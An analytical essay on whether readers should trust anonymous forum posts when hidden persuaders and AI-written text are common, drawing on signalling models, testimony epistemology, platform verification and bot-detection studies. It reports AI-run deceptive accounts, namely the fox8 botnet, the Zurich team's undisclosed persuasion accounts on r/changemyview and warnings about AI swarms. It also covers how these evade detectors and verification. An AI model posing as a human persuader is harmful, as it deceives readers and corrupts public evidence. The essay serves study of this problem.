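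Defenders can fairly answer that Morris's problem arises when readers judge speakers by what they say. Readers who distrust all anonymous accounts equally don't do this, so no statement can make an account look worse to them. Critics can reply that few readers will be so consistent, because people who have learned to distrust strangers will probably also start looking for signs of a bot. And if readers did ignore everyone equally, honest people could tell the truth without looking worse, but they would have no reason to post it.

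Morris's result also has limits that help the defender. It guarantees silence only when the present decision is minor compared with later ones. A regular poster may well care more about her future posts than about one thread, but Morris finds that a longer relationship has mixed effects on honesty. People who dislike lying for its own sake are more likely to keep telling the truth, and an adviser who can later prove what she knew has less to fear. If some advisers are biased toward yes and others equally toward no, honest ones can safely report the truth in a yes-or-no case, but when the options are more finely graded, their statements tend to cluster in the middle.

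Concern about the speaker's motives also has benefits for the listener. It leads some biased advisers to give better advice to look honest, and it helps the listener identify other biased advisers. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice.

The adviser could avoid this problem by speaking anonymously. In the last round of Morris's model, she has no reputation left to protect, and she tells the truth. If there is an even chance that she is honest, her yes raises the decision maker's belief from 50% to 58%. That is weak evidence, but it is more than he gets from a named adviser who is too worried to say what she thinks. A throwaway account puts a frightened speaker in much the same position, but a reader who distrusts all anonymous messages will ignore what she posts.

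### People who cannot safely identify themselves

An employee of the battery plant may have seen its internal air measurements. If she posts them with her name and job title, both readers and her employer can check who she is. A dissident who proves that he attended a banned meeting gives the police evidence against him. Someone who describes the side effects of a psychiatric drug can't prove that she takes it without revealing an illness she may have hidden from her colleagues.

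In each case, proving identity is riskier for the honest speaker than for a persuader, so it fails as a signal of honesty. A paid commentator with nothing to hide from his employer can happily sign his name, but a whistleblower can't. Readers who insist on a name will therefore lose many of the witnesses who know most about powerful people and organizations.

Another reason to protect anonymous speech, an old one in democratic theory, is that readers should judge an argument on its merits instead of by its author's rank. Moore quotes the eighteenth-century magazine publisher Christoph Martin Wieland, who held that the "most nameless son of this earth" had as much right to speak as the president of an academy. Post and Nunziato, in *Anonymous Political Speech*, make a similar point about speakers whom listeners would otherwise dismiss.

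A second reason comes from the economist Timur Kuran, whose work Moore discusses. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people misstating their views to match what they think is public opinion. Minority views may then fade because few people hear the arguments for them. They may also stay hidden until many people express them at once, which is how Kuran explains the rapid collapse of Soviet socialism. Anonymous speech lets the public learn sooner what people think.

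Moore argues, more modestly, that good discussion needs identities that are durable but not connected. An identity is durable if it is hard to discard and replace, and connected if readers can link it to the speaker's life elsewhere. People often confuse the two when they debate anonymity. Durability lets others challenge a speaker who contradicts herself, while connection exposes her to her family and employer. Many people hold back even in a face-to-face setting with no great danger. Moore cites a study of a Vermont town meeting where women were 49% of those present but made only 8% of the major statements of opinion.

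He supports this view with research on 50 million comments on the news site Huffington Post, which changed its rules twice between 2013 and 2015. Most of the drop in offensive language came when the site made new accounts harder to create but still allowed pseudonyms. When it moved comments to Facebook under real names, people spent less of their time replying to one another. These findings are about manners and conversation, so they don't show that pseudonymous comments were more accurate. The site also changed its rules for everyone at once, so other events may have contributed to the results.

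Defenders of blanket skepticism can use much of this to support their policy. Moore accepts that anonymous speech makes deception easier by hiding the speaker's interests, and he prefers durable pseudonyms to disposable ones. The skeptics' policy already exempts pseudonyms with a long record. But the plant employee may have only one thing to report, and if she has to spend two years building a record before anyone listens, her information may come too late. The policy would also discount every lasting pseudonym while the account was new.

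American law protects people in her position from a different threat, government punishment for withholding their names. On 27 April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". State law required her name and address, and after a school official complained, the elections commission fined her $100. Nobody suggested that the leaflets were false. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

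The Court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority", in a line quoted in a Federal Election Commission summary. Its majority opinion listed fear of retaliation, fear of ostracism and a wish for privacy as reasons to write anonymously. An unpopular writer might also leave off her name to stop readers from prejudging her. The opinion quoted an earlier ruling's observation that persecuted groups had criticized oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all", and noted that the Federalist Papers, which argued for ratifying the Constitution, were signed "Publius".

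The ruling limits what a government may require of speakers but gives them no right to be believed, so a reader can agree with it and still ignore unsigned leaflets. The judges were also divided on how much a name helps. Scalia, dissenting in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), pointed out that every state except California had some law of this kind. The Court had also said, in an earlier case about corporate political spending quoted in *The First Amendment Right to Political Privacy*, that identifying the source of advertising could help people evaluate its arguments.

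The U.S. Supreme Court answered Ohio's version of that point by saying that a private citizen's name adds little for a reader who has never heard of her. This also supports the skeptic, because if a stranger's name adds so little, real-name rules won't do much to make a forum post credible, and a skeptic has reason to discount named strangers too. McIntyre also stood at the meeting and handed out paper copies she had paid a printer to make, so her readers could be sure a person had gone to some trouble. An operator with a language model can produce the equivalent of her leaflet for every meeting in the state.

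### Whether a stranger's word is enough

McIntyre's readers could judge an argument about taxes from what they already knew, but to believe a report that fumes are making people ill, they would have to take someone's word for it. Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles people to believe something on another person's word.

One side, which includes David Hume and, more recently, Elizabeth Fricker, holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable and must have no unanswered reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that the positive reasons can't rest entirely on what other people say. Philosophers on this side worry about gullibility. Their standard examples include a random blogger on an arbitrary website, whom people could believe if they needed only to have no particular reason for doubt.

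The other side, which includes Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, holds that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. A traveler who asks a passerby the way to her hotel knows almost nothing about him, yet most people would say she is justified in believing his answer. Small children couldn't learn from their parents if they first had to establish that parents are reliable. Coady, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that many people have never seen a baby born and most have never examined the circulation of the blood; they believe in both because others have told them.

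Critics of blanket skepticism can draw on the second position. If trust is the proper starting point, the skeptic needs a reason to doubt this particular post, and being unable to check it isn't enough. Some would add a moral complaint. Miranda Fricker (a different philosopher from Elizabeth) argues that people wrong a speaker when they give her less credit than she deserves, and an honest witness whom everyone ignores has suffered something similar. The defender can answer that the policy involves no prejudice, since it treats all strangers alike. But it still falls hardest on people who can't safely prove who they are.

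Hidden persuaders weaken some of the arguments for default trust. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. Burge argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is likely to be a source of truth. But a language model instructed to win an argument produces intelligible messages without any disposition to tell the truth. The traveler's passerby is also a poor model for an anonymous account. The traveler chose whom to ask, and the passerby had no reason to expect her question. An operator chooses his readers and prepares what they will see.

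Yet the first position doesn't support blanket skepticism either. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that Hume thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from what others report. Requiring positive reasons for trust is less strict than refusing to look for them. A reader who knows nothing about a speaker may still find such reasons in the setting, for instance if the speaker has no apparent motive to lie about a closed bridge. Besides, the philosophical dispute is mainly about when a person may believe something outright. Someone who thinks a single post is too weak to justify belief can still let it raise her confidence a little.

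Psychological research raises a problem for both sides. The Stanford entry describes evidence, which some researchers dispute, that people are poor at recognizing when a speaker says something false. Opponents of Hume's view conclude that if hearers had to judge reliability for themselves, they would be entitled to believe very little. But some supporters of default trust require hearers to watch for reasons to doubt, and readers who can't recognize a false story will also miss many of those reasons.

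The two camps agree that a good enough reason for doubt cancels the right to believe. The existence of hidden persuaders could be such a reason for every anonymous post, depending on how common the persuaders are. In the λ model, if persuaders send one message in a hundred, a single supporting post should still leave the reader 89% sure that the neighbors are ill, so a reader who starts from trust has little reason to abandon it. She has a strong reason to do so if persuaders send half of all messages.

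## The middle position: trust that depends on records, costs and checks

If persuaders send half the messages on the battery-plant forum, a reader who could pick out the honest posts would gain half a point per message, while one who distrusts every post gains nothing. A reader who trusts selectively, based on records, costs and checks, tries to gain part of that half point.

This only works if honest people can supply such marks more easily than hidden persuaders can. Suppose 80% of honest messages come from accounts with a particular mark, such as a long history, and only 20% of persuaders' messages do. Among marked messages, λ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and a reader who trusts them gains an average of 0.4 points from each. Half of all messages carry the mark, so she averages 0.2 points per message overall. With her stakes, she gains from trusting marked messages only if honest messages carry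 the mark more than twice as often as persuaders' messages do.

Honest posters without the mark are worse off than when no account had one. Among unmarked messages, λ rises to 0.8, so a post supporting the claim leaves the reader only 54% sure of it, down from 63%. Anyone proposing a new mark therefore has to ask how easily persuaders could get it and which honest people would be unable to get it.

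### Why newcomers pay dues

A person who can easily change names can shed a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the story of a woman who won sympathy in an online chat group by claiming to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When members found her out, she joined other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and eventually claimed to be dying of AIDS. Her next group had good reason to be wary of newcomers, though most newcomers were presumably telling the truth.

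In each round of Friedman and Resnick's model, many players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, some players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see what each username has done, but a player can freely switch to a new username and look exactly like a new arrival.

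If usernames were permanent, players could cooperate almost all the time. They would cheat anyone who had misbehaved in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. This strategy fails when new usernames are free, because a player can cheat, collect 2 points instead of 1, and return under a new name, and the others will cooperate as they would with any newcomer.

The players could instead agree that everybody will stop cooperating forever once anybody cheats. That deters cheating in theory, but one mistake, or one player who enjoys causing trouble, would end all cooperation. In a large group, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

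The arrangement that survives is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, she cooperates and he sometimes cheats her. If a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are very rare, Friedman and Resnick's formula implies that he must cheat her in about 58% of such meetings. She then expects to lose about 0.05 points in her first round, while an established player expects to gain about 1.06. A player who cheats and then changes his name plays his next round as a newcomer, so he expects 1.11 fewer points from it. Since there is a one in ten chance that he will leave before that round, his expected loss is 1 point, equal to what he gained by cheating.

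With the dues, the group earns about 5% less than it would under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better. Any arrangement that deters cheating has to make an established name worth more than a new one. The least wasteful way to do that is to transfer points from newcomers to established players, who gain 1 of the 2 points that each cheated newcomer loses. The group could waive the dues after any round in which nobody misbehaved, but a large group hardly ever has such a round.

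This result supports the skeptics on one point, since some distrust of new accounts is unavoidable as long as people can freely take new names, however well-meaning the members are. But the dues in the model are only as large as needed to deter cheating, and an honest newcomer owes them for only one round. A forum's dues are more wasteful than the model's, because a reader who ignores a newcomer's post gains nothing from it.

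The proof assumes a large group with a small but steady rate of mistakes. It assumes that fewer than three players in ten leave each round and that nobody knows in advance when they will leave. It also assumes everyone can see who cheated. Forums don't meet that last condition when the cheating is lying about one's life, as it was on r/changemyview.

Each player in the model also uses one name at a time, but the Zurich team had 34 accounts. Dues deter a cheat only if he loses at least as much from them as he gains by cheating. A person who has to spend a month making friendly conversation before anyone listens may decide that lying isn't worth the trouble. But a language model can do this from a hundred accounts at once for very little money.

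### Entry fees and permanent names

A community could charge for each new name instead of mistreating newcomers. If the fee is at least as large as the gain from cheating, established members can welcome newcomers immediately. But the same fee matters more to some people than to others.

Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with a community of rich and poor members, in which a given fee hurts the poor a hundred times as much as the rich. If a tenth of the members leave each round, full cooperation is worth 10 points to the average member over her whole stay. To deter rich members, the fee has to cost them slightly more than 1 point, but it would then cost poor members more than 100, so none of them would join. The community could share the fees out among its members, but people who expected to leave early would still lose money, and others would stay just to collect the payments.

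A hidden persuader backed by a company resembles the rich member. A $20 fee per account would hardly deter the battery plant's competitor, but it might keep a neighbor who has only one thing to report from signing up.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a name that its owner can't replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one special username per community. People can still join under ordinary names, but nobody trusts those, so honest members choose the special ones. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation without dues or fees.

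The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain how this works with an envelope. The applicant writes her chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks her signature, makes sure she hasn't applied before, and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies his signature onto the letter, which she can show to the community as proof. Encryption can do the same electronically. The intermediary might still guess which name is hers from when it first appears, so she should wait a random length of time before using it.

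Permanent names have drawbacks too. The applicant has to prove her legal identity to the intermediary, who will know that she has joined the community even if he doesn't know her name there. A dissident may not dare to do that, and the other members will treat her like a cheat if she doesn't. A woman whose violent ex-husband has discovered her username can't start again under another. The system also doesn't stop an operator from paying fifty people to lend him their names.

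### Old accounts and verified humans

A lasting pseudonym has a history that readers can search, but the history doesn't show whether the account has always had the same owner. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), a company that wants its product recommended can buy an old Reddit account and some upvotes at about 2 cents each. Novaknown is a little-known site and takes the price from a seller's own page, so the figure may not be typical. But if old accounts are for sale at all, a persuader with money doesn't have to earn trust as a newcomer. A patient persuader can also build a good record himself, like the sender in Sobel's model of credibility.

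Platforms have begun to ask for proof that a person is behind an account. Reddit announced such checks in March 2026, a few weeks after its rival Digg shut down its app, blaming bots it couldn't control. Jacobs reports in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification* that Reddit checks only accounts that look automated, for instance because they post unusually fast. Their owners can prove they are human with a passkey (a login credential stored on a device), a face scan, or World ID, a digital ID from a company led by Sam Altman. In some countries Reddit may also require government identification, though it says this is "not the company's preferred method". Reddit also labels bots that provide useful services.

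A passkey requires someone to touch or look at a device, as Reddit's chief executive Steve Huffman explained in an interview covered in TechRadar's *Reddit har några idéer om hur de ska lösa sitt botproblem*. This shows that a human is present, but not that the person has only one account or wrote the text. IBTimes Singapore's *Reddit Launches Bot-Detection Checks With Face ID, World ID Verification* notes that Reddit's general rules allow AI-written posts, although moderators can forbid them in their own forums. A member of the Zurich team could have touched a key for each account and kept posting the same stories. Because Reddit asks for proof only after its systems flag an account, it wouldn't have asked for any from the 13 Zurich accounts those systems missed, unless the systems have improved since.

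Requiring one account per person would make it harder to fake ten strangers who agree. It might not reduce λ much, because a few accounts that post constantly can still send half the messages, so the platform would also have to limit how often each account can post.

Readers often need to know something more specific than whether the author is human. Friedman and Resnick describe a girl calling herself Kim, who said she was fifteen and deceived an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, many parents stopped posting. The members agreed to give a coordinator information confirming that they had premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers. Proof that Kim was human wouldn't have helped the group. The coordinator checked the fact that mattered, but parents had to hand over private details at a difficult time.

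As of early November 2026, Reddit still asked users to prove they were human only when it suspected a bot, according to Novaknown. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026) reported that Reddit also planned to require a login to browse, partly to stop automated copying of its pages. A login doesn't prove that a user is human, so readers would learn little from it about who wrote a comment.

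### Why careful writing no longer counts for much

A stranger with no record might try to show good faith by putting effort into a post. *How will Generative AI impact Communication?* (Gans, 2024) models why this works less well when AI can produce text that looks laborious. In the model, a reader decides which messages deserve attention. The more effort a sender makes, the more likely the reader is to recognize it. Senders with something valuable to say gain more from being read, so they can work just hard enough that the others won't bother to match them. The reader then gives attention only to messages that visibly took that much work.

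Gans represents AI as making effort harder to recognize. In his example, the reader recognizes effort e with probability μ√e, and AI reduces μ. If a sender with nothing valuable to say gains 1 point from being read, he will match any effort that costs less than his chance of getting the reader's attention, μ√e. The valuable sender therefore has to choose the effort at which the two are equal:

μ√e = e, so e = μ².

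The reader recognizes that effort with probability μ × √μ², which is also μ². If μ is 0.8, she attends to 64% of the valuable messages. If AI halves μ to 0.4, she attends to only 16%.

This model assumes that senders don't lie and that those with the least to offer are also the least eager for attention. But a hidden persuader may be more eager than anyone. Gans considers that possibility in a related model, where senders can invest in making their messages easier to read, and finds that the reader can no longer use this investment to tell good messages from bad. By that reasoning, even before language models, a polished message was poor evidence of honesty wherever persuaders had money.

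Two models from 2026 describe what happens when honest senders try to outdo imitators. In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers of differing ability submit work to employers who can't tell which parts came from AI. Less able workers buy AI output to improve their submissions, so more able workers have to submit more to stand out. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than they did before AI existed. If workers can also sell their output elsewhere and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work.

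*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) reaches a similar result for applicants writing cover letters. Over some range of quality, a weak applicant with AI can improve his letter more easily than a strong applicant can by hand. The strong applicant then has to write a far better letter to prove her ability, and if that takes too much effort, both submit letters of the same quality. She can also prove her ability with evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. But more verification doesn't always help the employer. In one of the paper's examples, expanding the trials leads the AI company to stop selling to strong applicants and start selling to weak ones, who then become indistinguishable from the strong. That result depends on how the company sets its prices, so the warning applies more to employers than to forums.

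In both models, stronger senders have at least some advantage in producing good work. Someone who really lives beside the battery plant may have no such advantage over a language model in writing a moving post about it. Written detail should therefore lose at least as much value on forums as in job applications, where *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the same problem.

A deposit that the author loses if her claim proves false would be a better signal than effort, because an honest author expects to get it back. Friedman and Resnick mention a similar bond for new members. But someone would have to rule on each disputed claim, and people with the least money would again find it hardest to take part.

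### Countries, cameras and claims

Platforms have information about their users that readers can't see. X, formerly Twitter, announced in October 2025 that it would display some of it, and launched its "About this Account" page worldwide in late November, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in Fortune. The page shows the country or region where an account seems to be based.

The display quickly contradicted some users' biographies. Dawn's *New X feature reveals surprising origins of Trump ‘fan accounts’* (2025) describes an Ivanka Trump fan account with more than a million followers, whose owner claimed to have voted in the 2024 American election. X placed the account in Nigeria and showed that its username had changed 11 times. X then suspended the account without explanation, according to Vanguard's *Based in US or Nigeria?* (2025). The investigator Benjamin Strick told reporters that his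 team could already show that a network of supposed American women was fake, and could now also see that many of the accounts operated from Thailand.

The display also made mistakes. Castanet's *How Canadian accounts got swept up in X's location feature accuracy issues* reports that the display placed Canada's Liberal Party and New Democratic Party in the United States. British Columbia's New Democrats, who had the same problem, blamed posting software that ran on an American server. The display listed Philip Mai, a Toronto researcher, in Germany, which he had recently visited. People can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another computer. X's head of product promised accuracy of "nearly 99.99%" after an upgrade. Ahmed Al-Rawi, who studies communication at Simon Fraser University, called the display an interesting place to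 start looking for clues but said he "would never rely on it".

Users and journalists looked for striking mismatches, so these cases don't show how common false biographies were or how often X got a location wrong. The display can test only whether the author lives where she says she does. A true location doesn't reveal motive, so a persuader hired in Ohio to post about Ohio politics would pass. The test might also fail an American who has moved to Lagos.

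Dissidents and persuaders also both want to hide their country on X. X lets people in countries that punish speech show only a region. Dawn describes two accounts that claimed to be Scottish and campaigned for independence. X's data showed that they used its Android app in Iran, and both then switched to showing only a region. X also planned to warn readers when an account seemed to be using a VPN. Thubron's *X wants to call you out for using a VPN* (2025) reports a NordVPN executive's objection that the warning could make journalists and activists look suspicious. His company sells VPNs, but many people do use them for safety. X was still displaying countries in October 2026 but didn't offer a way to filter accounts by them, according to TechyGeeksHome's *How to Block or Hide X (Twitter) Accounts by Country* (2026).

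For pictures and recordings, the equivalent is a record of the file's origin, which the C2PA standard attaches to the file itself. The European Union's AI Act instead requires AI companies to mark synthetic output in a form that software can read. Cetemen and Ozdenoren point to a proof that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any strong watermark without spoiling the content. A file without a mark may therefore still be synthetic.

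If the battery plant's neighbor posts a photograph with a valid origin record, readers have better reason to think that a camera took it. They still don't know whether the smoke is harmful or whether she photographed the only bad day of the year. Origin records don't help a witness whose phone doesn't create them, and a witness who is afraid of her employer may delete the record in case it identifies her. Nor do they make written testimony more credible, because anyone can retype AI-written text as their own.

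Readers can avoid most of these problems when they can check the claim themselves. If someone posts that a state inspector measured illegal fumes at the plant, and the report is public, a reader can look it up without trusting the poster. She still has to consider whether the poster left out, say, eleven clean inspections.

This method excludes people whose knowledge left no public trace. A survivor of abuse often can't point to a document. The plant employee who has seen internal air measurements could post them, but if only six people have access, that would come close to identifying her. Her best option may be to show them privately to a journalist or a moderator with an established reputation, who can check them and vouch for her. The public then has to decide how far to trust the person vouching.

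### When mistrust brings better evidence

Readers' doubts about such an institution can sometimes improve what it tells them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows how with the example of a country's leader who wants a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm will make a large investment if it is at least 75% sure the economy is good, none if it is less than 25% sure, and a small one in between. The leader asks the central bank for a report and announces in advance how the bank will prepare it.

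If the firm fully trusts the bank, the leader does best with a vague report that is right only 75% of the time. After a "good" report, the firm is 75% sure that conditions are good, just enough to make a large investment. It still makes a small investment after a "bad" report, because it is 25% sure that conditions are good. The firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as it would have earned without a report.

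Now suppose the firm thinks there is a one in three chance that the leader has secretly dictated the result. She would always dictate "good". The vague report would no longer get her a large investment, because "good" would leave the firm only 62.5% sure that the economy is good. To get one, she has to commission a report that is always right when she doesn't interfere. If the economy is bad, the firm then sees "good" only when she has interfered, which happens a third of the time. "Good" therefore leaves the firm 75% sure again, and "bad" now proves that the economy is bad. The firm's expected profit rises to 1/3, so it does better with a bank it partly distrusts.

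A little more mistrust eliminates the gain. If the chance of interference exceeds one in three, even the most accurate report can't make the firm 75% sure. The leader then has nothing to gain by telling the firm anything useful, and the firm's profit falls back to 1/4. Lipnowski and colleagues find that mistrust can produce such a gain when a fully trusted sender would have withheld some useful bad news.

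The battery plant's owner might be in the leader's position if he commissioned an air-quality study. Neighbors who suspected him of interfering could push him to hire a better laboratory and publish its methods before the results came in. If they were certain he would rewrite the findings, he would have no reason to pay for a good study.

An anonymous account usually can't commit to a method in advance. In the model, this is equivalent to certain interference, and mistrust doesn't lead such a sender to provide anything better. But an anonymous poster can still attach evidence that readers can check. Skeptics give posters a reason to do this only if they keep reading strangers' posts and following their links.

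## Whether readers suspect hidden persuaders, and whom they suspect

Distrust can push posters toward better evidence, or shield a reader from a flood of fake posts, only if readers feel about the right amount of it. To apply the one-third cutoff from the battery-plant example, a reader needs some idea of how common persuaders are, and she has to think of them while she reads.

### How common hidden persuaders are

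The best-documented network of AI-run accounts was discovered because its operators carelessly let some accounts post ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT used to refuse some instructions with a stock sentence containing the words "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched almost seven months of Twitter for the phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. Most were probably not bots, since the researchers judged 76 of a sample of 100 to be people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. By searching for those links, the researchers found a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites.

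The fox8 accounts posted stolen selfies, followed and answered one another, and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Most were more than seven years old, so a reader who judged accounts by age would have trusted them. Software built to recognize AI text couldn't separate their posts from human ones. Writing in Salon in 2026, Menczer called fox8 "only the tip of the iceberg", because better programmers would filter out the posts that gave the bots away. That is a good reason to expect other networks, but it doesn't show how many there are. He also wrote that the bots had gathered significant numbers of followers. In the 2023 paper, the average was 74 followers, about 14 of whom were other fox8 accounts.

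Menczer also helped write *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a widely signed warning that "swarms" of AI accounts may come next. These accounts would keep lasting identities, coordinate, adapt to replies and need little human oversight. The paper presents the harms as conditional, depending partly on how platforms are designed, but Menczer wrote in Salon that the threat "is no longer theoretical". Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, are more cautious. They report "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect teams of people using AI tools to come first. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as a swarm. The distinction hardly matters to a forum reader, since λ includes the accounts' messages whether software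 or a hired strategist directs them.

Nobody has a sound estimate of λ. The closest available figure is for AI-written text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an earlier study that ran a detector over 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and put the AI-written share at about 2.5%. But that share includes posts by people who used a chatbot to fix their grammar and deceived no one about who they are. Detectors also make mistakes, and when AI text is this rare, false detections can outnumber correct ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of human posts would report 2% on a forum with no AI text. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) adds that social media posts are short and varied and that researchers lack good collections of AI-written posts to test detectors on. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Menczer says researchers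 can no longer get the platform data needed to monitor this kind of manipulation.

Even an exact figure for a whole platform could mislead an individual reader, because persuaders don't reach everyone equally. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content. Suppose persuaders wrote 1% of everything users saw on a platform, their posts were spread as unevenly as Russia's, and each user saw the same number of posts. Then λ would be 70% for 1% of users and about 0.3% for everybody else. The first group should ignore single posts and the second should hardly worry, but a reader couldn't tell from the platform's average which group they were in.

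### What readers assume when nobody tells them anything

Even without a figure to go on, readers might be wary by habit. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested this on 647 Americans. Each participant imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny's job, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all four, with light editing. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email unaided, another that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about how Alex had written the email, and the instructions didn't mention AI. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, trustworthiness and intelligence.

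| What readers learned about the email | Average impression of Alex (0 is the overall average) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it unaided | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about how Alex's email was written judged him about as favorably as those who were assured that he wrote every word. The small difference between the two groups is well within chance. Yet 46% of the participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone else in the previous two weeks, and on average they guessed that 32% of Americans did so at least weekly. They knew enough to be suspicious but didn't apply that knowledge to Alex's email.

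A reminder made some difference. If readers who were unsure averaged the other two impressions, weighted by how likely they thought each kind of authorship was, their ratings imply that they saw about a 19% chance that AI wrote the email, though a chatbot had written it in every case. No participant stated this figure.

Zhu and Molnar repeated the test seven months later with 654 new participants, using a social media post, text messages apologizing for a canceled dinner, and a dating profile. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* that the result was the same. Molnar adds in The Conversation that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who never used it. The researchers can't yet say what does make people warier. Molnar told Dolan that teachers, by contrast, can slide into "full-on paranoia" about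 their students' essays, and he is now testing whether high stakes or a bad personal experience makes people suspicious.

These experiments come close to the situation on a forum but don't reproduce it. The scenarios were imaginary, and nobody lost anything by trusting Alex. Participants judged a person's character, not whether a factual claim was true. Most importantly, Alex was a person in every version. A reader who never wonders whether her friend used a chatbot might still wonder whether a stranger who praises a cryptocurrency is a person. The members of r/changemyview apparently didn't wonder, if the Zurich team's account is right, but that is one forum, and the team had an interest in reporting this.

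### How well people do when they look

In most tests of whether people can recognize AI writing, participants are told in advance that some of the text is AI-written. The results should therefore overstate how well readers would do without that warning, since some wouldn't think to look.

People are still poor at recognizing AI-generated content. Zhu and Molnar cite four journal studies from 2021 to 2024 for the view that people largely cannot tell it from human work. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from research mainly on pictures and video, where accuracy often falls toward chance as the fakes improve.

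In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 67% of the human posts but only 43% of those that AI had altered. They were as likely to call an altered post human as to call it AI, and when they were unsure they leaned toward human. Telling the model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts more likely to pass as human.

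This level of skill helps only a little. Participants wrongly labeled about 22% of the human posts as AI. If the reader on the battery-plant forum had the same skill and acted on every supporting post she didn't label as AI, she would act on 78% of the honest posts and 57% of the persuaders'. At λ = 0.5 she would lose about 0.18 points per message, compared with 0.5 if she trusted everyone and nothing if she ignored the forum. The share of persuaders she could tolerate would rise from 33% to about 40%. This assumes that persuaders' posts are as easy to spot as the LinkedIn posts, most of which probably came from people with nothing to hide.

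Groups may do a little better than individuals. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), people reported accounts they suspected, and the researchers assumed the group believed every unreported account was human. Across 305 accounts, the group was right 64.5% of the time, more often than the competing detection software. But about a third of the accounts it reported belonged to people, who on a real forum would lose their audience or perhaps their accounts.

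Surfshark, which sells privacy software and so gains when people worry about bots, ran a larger test as a game. Help Net Security's *Bots with good manners are better at fooling people on social media* reports that the 1,722 participants caught 40% of the bots they saw. That rate alone is a poor measure of skill, because someone who labeled 40% of all comments as bots at random would score the same. Participants caught about half of the hostile bots but only 38% of the friendly ones. They missed more bots and accused more real people on serious subjects such as women's rights than on light ones such as pineapple on pizza. If that holds outside the game, suspicion is least accurate on the subjects where somebody is most likely to pay for persuasion.

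### Which accounts people check

*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) examined accounts that people had chosen to check themselves, whereas in laboratory tests researchers choose the accounts. Botometer, a free service at Indiana University, scored any Twitter account from 0 (humanlike behavior) to 1 (botlike behavior). Its logs run from September 2020 to June 2023. After removing what looked like bulk queries from researchers and scripts, Elmas had about 1.2 million checks of 835,000 accounts.

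The defense is to distrust strangers with no record, but Botometer's users mostly checked accounts that had one. The typical checked account was almost four years old and had 591 followers. In a sample of everyone tweeting at the time, the typical account was half that age and had 154 followers. About 4% of checked accounts were a month old or less, compared with 9% of the sample. Usernames ending in a long string of digits, which many people see as a sign of a bot, were barely more common among checked accounts than elsewhere.

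Subject matter made a bigger difference. The accounts people checked were far more likely to post about politics, cryptocurrency or things for sale, and far less likely to post about pop groups or sport. Fan accounts fit the popular image of a bot because they post constantly, repeat themselves and hide their owners' names, but hardly anyone checked them. Elmas suggests that people may respond more to what an account advocates than to how automated it looks.

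Visibility could explain part of this pattern, because people only check accounts they have seen, and old accounts with many followers are seen more. Botometer's users were also mostly looking at English-language accounts and may seldom have come across Korean pop fans. People may also check an account out of curiosity as easily as out of suspicion. Elmas acknowledges these problems, which can't be resolved using the logs.

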